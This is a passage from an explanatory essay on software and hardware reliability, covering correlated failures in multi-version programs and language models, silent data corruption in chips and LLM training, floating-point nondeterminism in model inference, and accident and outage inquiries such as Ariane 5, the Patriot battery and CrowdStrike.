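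Rinard and colleagues tried the new compiler on five widely used programs with known memory errors, including the web server Apache and the mail programs Sendmail and Pine. All five kept working through inputs that would otherwise have crashed them or let an attacker in. In Sendmail, an over-long address lost its excess characters, and the program's ordinary checks then rejected it as invalid. In Pine, a single message with an unusual sender name could prevent a user from opening their mailbox. With the new compiler, the message list showed a shortened name, and the user could still read the message.

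The method suits servers because they handle many short, separate requests, so the damage from one request seldom reaches the next. In a program that computes a payroll or a bridge design, an invented number may go into everything that follows, and the result can look normal. The method may also send a program down a path its programmers never considered, perhaps one where it compares a password with an invented value. Users may never learn that anything went wrong, so faults may go unreported and unrepaired. The extra checks made some operations in Pine several times slower, though still fast enough that a user would not notice the delay.

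### Several versions and a vote

Engineers often protect equipment against the failure of a part by installing three copies of it and following the majority. Three copies of the same program don't protect against a fault in the code, because all three will give the same wrong answer to the same input. The two computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket failed together for this reason. *N*-version programming tries to avoid this problem by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking a vote among the results.

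The attraction is clear from the arithmetic in Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of the NASA paper on ultra-reliable software. Suppose each of three versions fails with probability *p* on any run, and the vote fails when at least two versions do. If the versions fail independently, the probability that the vote fails is

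3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3*p*².

For *p* = 10⁻⁶ this is 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, the system would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour, compared with about one in 280 for each version alone. If the three versions always failed on the same inputs, voting would not help, and the system's chance of failing would also be about one in 280. So nearly all of the claimed reliability depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

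Butler and Finelli point out that tests can't establish that the versions fail independently in a system this reliable. If two versions fail on the same run, the whole system fails, so joint failures must be at least as rare as the system's reliability target requires. Showing that they are takes as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly, the impossible task the vote was meant to avoid.

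In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple missile-defence program that examined a set of radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

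Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If each version had failed independently at its observed rate, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with high statistical confidence.

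Supporters of the method, including Avižienis, who had developed it at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the experiment was not a fair trial because the programmers were inexperienced, the acceptance tests were too light, and the experiment had not followed the method's rules for keeping teams apart and resolving doubts about the specification. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only whether versions fail independently, and had never claimed that multiple versions were useless. They added that the critics' own experiments had also relied on students. The objection about testing has some force, since heavier testing would have removed some of the shared faults. But it would also have removed faults that weren't shared, and nobody could assume that the remaining faults would be independent.

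Voting did improve reliability in the same data. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote failed on about 37, averaged over every possible group of three. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. An engineer might reasonably pay for a 19-fold improvement over a single version, provided that the safety calculation doesn't assume independence.

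### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Versions can fail together without sharing a mistake. Eckhardt and Lee had explained why in 1985, with a model in which some inputs are harder than others. Let *θ*(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. The chance that one version fails on a random input is the average of *θ*, written E[*θ*]. Two versions written separately both fail on a given *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)², so over all inputs the chance that both fail is

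E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate we would expect if the programs failed independently. The variance Var(*θ*) is positive unless every input is equally hard. So even if the teams never communicate and make their mistakes at random, their programs will fail together more often than the first term alone would give.

For example, suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and that each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of the rest. One version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000.

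Some of the coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment fit this model, because different programmers had made different mistakes that showed up on the same awkward arrangements of points. In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams required to use different methods, such as different algorithms. In the extended model, a covariance replaces the variance and measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The covariance can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. So in principle, requiring teams to use different methods can reduce joint failures more than just keeping the teams apart.

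Language models raise the same problem, because developers often ask several models the same question and take a vote, or have one model check another. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Using a second model from another company is therefore a weaker safeguard than one might expect, especially if both models are good.

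## The gap between code and the hardware that runs it

Danglot and colleagues deliberately changed values in running programs, but hardware sometimes does this by accident. Source code describes a machine that steps from one exact state to the next, while the real machine runs on voltages that vary continuously, and engineers have to make them behave like digits.

### How voltages become digits

In a long-established family of five-volt chips, a component that sends a 0 must hold its output at 0.4 volts or less, and the component that receives it must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. To send a 1, a component must supply at least 2.4 volts, and the receiver must treat anything from 2.0 volts upwards as a 1. The 0.4-volt gap in each case is the noise margin, the amount by which interference can shift a signal without changing the digit.

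Small errors could still add up over a long chain of components, so each gate (a small circuit that combines digits) also restores the signal. An inverter, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If it receives 0.8 volts, the highest voltage accepted as a 0, it must put out at least 2.4 volts, a good 1. If it receives 2.0 volts, the lowest voltage accepted as a 1, it must put out no more than 0.4 volts. Its output must therefore fall by at least 2 volts as its input rises by 1.2 volts, so between those two inputs the gate enlarges small differences instead of removing them.

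Every wire passes through the middle range when its digit changes. To make this harmless, designers use a clock, a regular pulse that triggers the memory elements to store the digits on their wires. They space the pulses far enough apart for every wire to settle in between.

### Buridan's ass

The clock protects only signals that are synchronised with it. A key press or a message from another computer can arrive at any moment, including just as the clock ticks. A memory element may then sample the voltage while it is changing and hover between 0 and 1, a condition called metastability.

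In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argues that no design can rule this out. The title refers to an old puzzle, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, in which an ass starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is the position at time *t* of an ass that started at *x*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1. If the laws of physics are continuous, *A*ₜ(*x*) is a continuous function of *x*, so it takes every value between 0 and 1. Some starting point therefore leaves the ass at ½ at time *t*, and starting points close enough to that one also leave it short of both bales. This holds for every *t*, including times long enough for the ass to starve.

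In the computer, *x* is the moment when the signal arrives, and *A*ₜ(*x*) is the voltage in the memory element a time *t* after the tick. A signal that arrives early enough gives 5 volts and one that arrives too late gives 0, so some arrival time in between gives 2.5. One circuit may read that as a 0 and another as a 1. Handling a key press one instruction later makes little difference, but all the computer's parts have to agree on when to handle it.

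People tend to look for ways to avoid this indecision. A driver at a railway crossing who resolves to stop whenever it is unclear whether there is time to cross must still decide whether it is unclear. Lamport argues that random vibration doesn't help either, because it is just as likely to shake one perfectly balanced ass out of indecision as to shake another into it. He is less sure about quantum mechanics, for which he analyses one device and offers no general proof.

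Engineers can make such failures rarer by having the computer wait before it uses the result. Near the balance point, a small imbalance *v*₀ in the memory element grows as *v*₀e^(*t*/τ), where τ depends on the circuit. The element is still unsettled at time *t* only if *v*₀ was smaller than some threshold times e^(−*t*/τ), so the chance of this shrinks exponentially with time. Suppose τ is 20 trillionths of a second and the circuit catches a changing signal 200,000 times a second. If the computer waits half a nanosecond, it will fail about once every four days, but waiting a whole nanosecond reduces this to about once in 800 million years. Lamport thinks that some computers probably failed once or twice a week before designers recognised the problem.

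### Chips that miscalculate

Designers can make metastability as rare as they like by adding a short delay. They have had less success with defective chips. Most software is written on the assumption that a broken processor will crash, but some defective processors give wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption.

In *Cores that don't count*, Govindaraju (2021) and other engineers at Google reported that a few of the company's processor cores (the parts that execute instructions) occasionally miscalculated, although they had passed the manufacturer's tests. The defect may affect only one component of a core, so a small change to a program can greatly change how often the program gets wrong results.

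At Facebook, now Meta, files were disappearing from a database. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced the loss to core 59 of a single machine. Before decompressing a file, a program computed its size and skipped it if the size was 0. To do this it had to raise numbers to a power, and core 59 got some powers wrong:

| Calculation | Correct whole-number part | Result on core 59 |
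|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁶⁸ | 652 | 0 |
| 1.1⁷⁸ | 1,692 | 1,692 |

Someone who applied Dijkstra's hammer method here, and tried only the powers 52 and 78, would have passed the core as sound.

Dixit and colleagues found hundreds of such processors in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines. Later figures are similar. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips silently corrupt data, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 hardware platforms. They also estimate that factory tests miss manufacturing defects in about 5,000 chips per million, while the industry expects at most 500. Meta (2025) also reports silent data corruption in about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the bit flips that engineers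 used to worry about.

Even a defective processor gives correct results almost all the time. In Google's tests, the median defective processor produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every 51 days of checking.

One wrong result in 51 days matters more when thousands of chips work on a single calculation. Companies train a large language model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers to fit a mass of text, using thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips for weeks or months. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that silent corruption disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models every week or two, and the training of Meta's Llama 3 six times in 54 days. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents detected in 35 million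 GPU-hours at the Chinese company ByteDance, equivalent to one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. These rates are surprisingly close, given that the companies use different chips and detect corruption in different ways. ByteDance's system checked only a sample of some calculations, so its true rate may be higher.

Only three of the 18 incidents visibly disrupted training. Some corruption is masked, as in the experiments on ordinary programs. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits during the training of small language models. The models' numbers are stored in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets the scale. In their first experiment, only flips in the exponent made the model measurably worse. Flips in the lower exponent bits raised its error, and flips in the higher ones produced "not a number", a marker for an invalid result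 that can spread through the whole calculation. But they also found that a trained model's internal numbers could differ from those of an undisturbed run even when it performed no worse.

Real faults may do more damage than these single-bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in a GPU's logic gates, in which most of the resulting bit flips affected more than one bit at once.

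### Finding the bad chip

In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues, a second ByteDance team, studied 23 defective GPUs and found that standard hardware tests miss more than 60 per cent of such devices. Some GPUs went wrong only in certain operations or on numbers of a certain size. When the team replayed the calculation that had first revealed the defect, some failed every time and others only once in 100 million replays. Monitoring the calculation closely made two of the GPUs fail less often.

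Engineers who don't suspect the hardware look for a bug in the code, sometimes for weeks. In one of the team's cases, a line of code took a remainder to keep an index within the bounds of a table. The GPU got the remainder wrong, so the program crashed a few lines later when it tried to read past the end of the table, even though the code was correct.

Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects, including weaknesses that appear only after some use. Zheng and colleagues blame wear, because 40 per cent of the faults they tracked were first noticed around a year after installation. But a fault that shows up once in 100 million replays could easily go unnoticed for a year, so some of these may have been there from the start. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every test after a reboot and went wrong again a month later.

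### An aircraft pitches down

Radiation can flip a bit in a chip that has no defect. Altenbernd and colleagues call this comparatively rare on the ground, but an airliner at cruising altitude is hit by a few hundred times as many of the particles that cause it.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, while the autopilot was on. It briefly lost height and diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. On 28 November the company announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, had the same vulnerability. The European regulator ordered airlines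 to fix them before their next normal flight, and warned that in the worst case an uncommanded movement of the elevators could overstress the airframe.

For most of the aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous version of the computer's software, which took two or three hours. Some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 were still waiting.

The older software can't have stopped particles from hitting the chip, so presumably it was better at detecting or discarding corrupted values. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the particle caused an error in the computer's state, and the newer software didn't prevent that error from becoming a failure.

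Scientists have since questioned whether the Sun was responsible. Clive Dyer, who studies space weather at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation on 30 October had been unremarkable, and suggested that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system caused the fault. Either explanation is hard to confirm, because a particle that flips a bit usually leaves no lasting mark on the chip. The difference matters because cosmic rays arrive all the time and airlines can't avoid them by watching for solar storms.

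### What the instructions leave out

Two other gaps affect chips that work as designed. The first is in computer memory, which stores bits as tiny electric charges in rows of cells. The rows are so close together that heavy use of one can disturb its neighbours, so a program that repeatedly reads one value can change another. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found this effect in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including all those made in 2012 and 2013. Manufacturers added protections, but in 2021 other researchers changed stored bits in all 40 modules they tested from a newer generation. In 2025 a team did the same in all 15 modules it tested from the next generation, all made by one manufacturer.

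The other gap concerns time. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts on the instructions there before it has evaluated the condition. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, leaving every value the program can read as it would have been otherwise. But the discarded work leaves traces in the processor's fast temporary memory, which affect how long later operations take. An attacker may be able to infer passwords or other secrets from these delays, even though no instruction returns them. In January 2018 researchers published two families of such leaks, Spectre and Meltdown. They confirmed Spectre on processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and thought Meltdown might affect nearly every Intel processor since 1995. Instruction definitions normally cover the values produced but not the time taken, so a proof based on them wouldn't rule out either leak.

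### When the order of addition matters

Arithmetic can depart from the code even on a perfect chip. Language models often use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers from there to 512. The sum 257 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the rounding rule sends it to 256. So

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

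If a program adds up a thousand 1s one at a time in this format, the total stops rising at 256. If it adds them in groups of eight and then adds the groups, it gets exactly 1,000. Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, where a count would stop rising only at 16,777,216, but smaller rounding differences still depend on the order of addition.

GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the split can vary. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job with the chips connected in different ways, which changed the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The model's measured error shifted slightly, which makes it harder to tell errors caused by a defective GPU from ordinary rounding.

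The same effect explains why a finished language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even with random choice turned off. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by scoring every possible next token. A setting called temperature determines how much chance enters into the choice. At zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

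Horace He of the company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by giving a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the point where they named Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

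Horace He found that when a language model gives different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off, the main cause is how the server groups requests. It processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it splits the sums, which can change the rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference in the last digit can determine which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's processors finish their work, but this was mostly not responsible, since the relevant calculations gave identical results when He repeated them on the same data. The program is still deterministic, but its input includes how many other people are using the server, which no user can see.

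When He rewrote the relevant calculations so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed the job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some further work. At ByteDance, by contrast, making training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. A training job repeats much the same calculation at every step, whereas the load on a server varies.

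The differences can affect how well a model appears to perform. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of a small reasoning model varied by up to 9 percentage points at temperature zero, depending on batch size and the type and number of GPUs. Most of the variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

### A compiler drops the best word

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the decline to three separate bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a problem with numerical precision and a fault in a compiler, the program that translates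 source code into machine instructions.

On Google's TPU chips, Claude's code calculated the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit arithmetic. The compiler moved some of these operations to 32-bit, which the chip handles natively. As a result, two steps that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes gave different results, and the most probable token was excluded from selection. Anthropic's engineers had noticed tokens going missing in December 2024 and added a workaround.

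In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. They did not know that it had also been hiding a fault in the compiler. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors also depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

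Anthropic withdrew the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. Eight days later the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), recorded that an older model, Opus 3, had also been affected. The engineers switched to an exact method and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit arithmetic, even though this was slightly slower. The company's regular evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

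## Accident inquiries and studies of outages

Anthropic's account of the missing tokens is a postmortem, an explanation that engineers write after a failure. Governments and space agencies likewise hold inquiries to explain serious accidents. Postmortems and inquiry reports cover details that laboratory experiments leave out, such as how a fault got past the people who might have caught it and what happened between the first error and the final failure.

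### A number too large for Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off from French Guiana, broke up and destroyed itself. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single conversion between two number formats.

The rocket had two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out its attitude and movement. Before launch, while the rocket stood still, a program in each unit found the vertical and true north. The program also calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal speed the unit sensed. It converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no larger than 32,767. During the flight the number passed that limit. The processor signalled an error, the program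 had no instructions for dealing with it, and the unit shut down.

The standby unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, which tore off the boosters and set off the self-destruct system.

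The alignment program served no purpose after lift-off. The engineers had taken it from Ariane 4, where it ran for about 40 seconds into the flight. This let a launch crew restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers preferred not to change software that worked. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias could not come near the limit in those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

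The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in such conversions, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and because they believed that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against a trajectory. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on it. The simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real units.

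When investigators ran the software with the trajectory of the lost flight, it failed in the same way. The fault would therefore presumably have destroyed every Ariane 5 that flew a similar path, and one realistic test would have exposed it. Like the fault in binary search, it had been harmless until the code's operational profile changed.

Shutting down the processor did as much damage as the overflow. The specification required a shutdown after any such error because the designers were thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense. Stopping is the safer response in binary search, but on Ariane 5 it was wrong because nothing in flight depended on the horizontal bias. The Board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best estimates, and the European Space Agency promised "no processor shutdown" in its response, *Ariane 501* (1996).

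### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot interceptors guarding the air base there never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, attributes the failure to the battery's clock.

After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and ignored everything outside a region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011...), and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it off, which made the stored value too small by about one part in a million.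 The calculated time therefore fell further behind the true time the longer the battery ran.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could track a Scud if the gate had shifted by less than 50 per cent. Israeli recordings showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, and since the error grew in proportion to running time, it would have reached 50 per cent after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived, so it had probably been unable to track one for about 80 hours.

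*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, which Skeel published a few months after GAO's report, attributes the miss to an incomplete software change as well as to rounding. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are behind by a third of a second, the error disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. During the war, programmers modified the software to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and one change was a more accurate conversion of the clock time. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not put it in all of them. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled, and in this respect the battery tracked worse than it would have with the old conversion throughout.

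The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, and released corrected software on the 16th. On the 21st it warned Patriot crews that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but didn't say how long, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so many hours. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock and taken at most 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Even an accurate clock might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

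Only the failure's final effect was abrupt. Anyone who had logged the position of targets within the range gate would have seen them drift from its centre hour by hour. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared that one might shut the system down.

### When the specification is wrong

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who tested independently written versions of a program with John Knight, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties. In her view, software involved in accidents has usually done what its specification required, and the dangerous mistake was in the requirements. She therefore expects more reliable components to do little for safety unless engineers also analyse how the whole system could do harm.

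One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a false signal from sensors in the lander's legs. When the legs unfolded high above the surface, the jolt could make the sensors signal a landing. The software would have stored this signal and shut off the engines when it began checking for touchdown, about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's requirements didn't describe them.

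Much of the Ariane accident fits Leveson's argument. The Board remarked that the inertial unit's supplier "was only following the specification" when it made the processor stop after an error. But the decision to leave three variables unprotected was a design judgement based on faulty reasoning, and the programmers who updated the Patriot missed some of the places they had to change. How many accidents fit also depends on which specification one uses. The inertial unit met its own specification but not the requirement that the rocket reach orbit.

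### Small errors, badly handled

Single accidents can't show which kinds of mistake are common. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 randomly chosen failures that users of five widely used systems had reported since 2010. All five, including the databases Cassandra and HBase, store or process data across many computers and are supposed to keep working when some of those computers fail. The researchers read the code and the developers' discussions for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

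The study classed 48 of the failures as catastrophic because most or all users lost their data or normal access to the system. In 44 of these, or 92 per cent, the system detected a small error that need not have done much harm, but its error-handling code made things worse. Faulty error handling contributed to only 25 per cent of the other failures.

Many of the mistakes were crude. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the code ignored an error or only logged it. In another 8 per cent, code meant to shut the system down for one serious error also did so for harmless ones. In one case, a programmer had left only a "TODO" comment and a log message where the error handling should have been, which took down a cluster of 4,000 nodes. These three kinds of mistake account for 35 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In a further 23 per cent, the handling code was so wrong that running it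 once in a test would have exposed the fault. Yuan and colleagues think simple tests or careful reading would have caught the mistakes in both groups, which make up 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures.

With only 48 cases, that figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 21 of the 48 came from HBase. To find such mistakes before they caused trouble, the researchers wrote a tool that looks for three of the crude patterns and ran it on nine systems. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 instances of bad practice, and the systems' developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these when the paper appeared.

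Of the failures, 77 per cent required more than one event, such as starting a service or losing contact with a node, and the order usually mattered. None required a particular value in the users' data, and few resembled the single flipped bit that worried Dijkstra. In one example, three routine events left data stored on only one node. First, a user uploads a block of data to a file system, which labels it version 100 and puts it on a list of blocks to copy to another node. The user then adds to the block, which becomes version 101, but the list is not updated. When a second node starts up, the system sends the first node a request to copy version 100. The first node has only version 101, so it rejects the request and the block is not copied.

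The number of possible event sequences is enormous, but 90 per cent of the failures required no more than three events, and 98 per cent could occur on three nodes or fewer. Testers could therefore reproduce most of them on a small system if they knew which events to combine. In 76 per cent of cases the system had logged an explicit error message, although in the failures the researchers reproduced, this was typically one of about 800.

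### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some outages continue after their trigger has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named these metastable failures. Suppose a web service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background task briefly cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to queue, and the programs that sent them send them again when no answer arrives in time. The service now receives 1,400 requests a second. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but that is still too low to handle the load, so requests keep timing out and the programs keep resending them.

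For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports for metastable failures, which continue after their original trigger is gone. They found 21 cases, though some reports were too vague for them to be certain, and added one from Twitter. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages over the previous decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. About 45 per cent started with an engineering mistake, such as a faulty configuration, and about 35 per cent with a spike in load.

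Whether a service recovers depends on how severely the first disturbance affects it. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can answer 35 requests at each time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and resend any request not answered within four steps. These numbers put the tipping point at around 140 waiting requests, which is four steps' work. If a surge leaves 100 requests waiting, the server gets through them in about three steps, nobody resends anything, and the queue shrinks by five at every step. If it leaves 200 waiting, a new request waits nearly six steps, so clients send it at least twice. At least 60 requests then arrive at each step, and the queue grows by 25 or more.

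In this case, a small difference has a large effect while every component works as designed. Huang and colleagues conclude that no specific bug or hardware failure is the root cause. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reply that every failure is caused by a fault, and that this one lies in how the components interact, because each component's mechanism for stabilising itself destabilises the other. The disagreement is partly about the word "fault", but it also affects the repair. Engineers usually end such an outage by turning away users. In the simulated system, they could prevent it by having the server answer new requests before repeated ones.

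Telephone engineers solved much the same problem decades ago. *Falling off the cliff*, by Coady, Cox and colleagues, describes how exchanges normally connect calls in the order they arrive, but connect the newest first when overloaded. More callers then get through promptly, and fewer hang up and redial.

Operators accept the risk of metastable failure because avoiding it is expensive. A database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service with 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, deals with 90 per cent of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, so the company would need ten times the database capacity to be safe without it. It can also be hard to tell how close a system is to this kind of failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues) describes testing for this weakness as infeasible unless engineers first narrow down the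 huge number of combinations of settings and conditions.

Tests sometimes cause failures. On a busy day, Twitter's engineers deliberately raised the load on a mature service that had run well for years. As its queue grew, the program spent more time clearing unused data from memory, which slowed its work and made the queue longer. The share of successful requests began to fall at about the 48th minute, and the operators started turning away traffic about 35 minutes later. Even when the load was more than 20 per cent lower than before the peak, the success rate was still falling, and the service recovered only when they restarted it.

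### Neither working nor stopped

Even serious failures often leave software running. In Yuan and colleagues' sample of 198 failures, a program stopped unexpectedly in 74. In the others, it gave wrong results (44), lost or endangered data (40), hung (23), became extremely slow (12) or used up a resource (5).

Systems that are supposed to recover automatically cope badly with components that only partly work, because they usually check whether each component is alive and replace it only if it isn't. A disk that answers such a check at once but takes ten seconds to read a file will pass. In *Gray Failure* (2017), Huang, Guo and colleagues argue from experience with large cloud systems that major breakdowns tend to come more from subtle faults like this than from components that stop cleanly. The key feature, in their view, is that these faults are visible to applications but not to the failure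 detectors.

Hardware can also fail by slowing down without stopping. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of such failures from 12 institutions and found that every major type of component can fail this way. Vibration slowed some disks a thousandfold, to 100 kilobytes a second, and a lack of power made some processors run at half speed.

Part of a large computer system can slow down without stopping, but this is graceful degradation only if the rest of the system can adapt. CNN's website degraded gracefully on 11 September 2001, when demand rose to 20 times its normal level. Its operators removed pictures and advertisements from the pages and took over servers from the company's other sites. By contrast, a slow disk that nobody has noticed can hold up every machine waiting for its data.

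### Three recent outages

Operators often use staged release to limit the damage from faulty changes. They apply a change to a few machines first and extend it to the rest only if those machines keep working. Three large outages in 2024 and 2025 show that the protection this gives depends heavily on which changes operators release this way.

The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file of new detection rules, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. According to the company's analysis, the rules could refer to 21 fields of data, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never read it. The new file required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its data. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many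 machines crashed again each time they restarted, because the program runs in the core of Windows and starts with the computer. Technicians had to repair these machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

A staged release would almost certainly have helped CrowdStrike, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. If it had started with 1 per cent of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company already released new versions of its program in stages, but it sent rule files to everyone at once, after an automatic check that wrongly assumed all 21 fields were present. It has since started releasing rule files in stages too.

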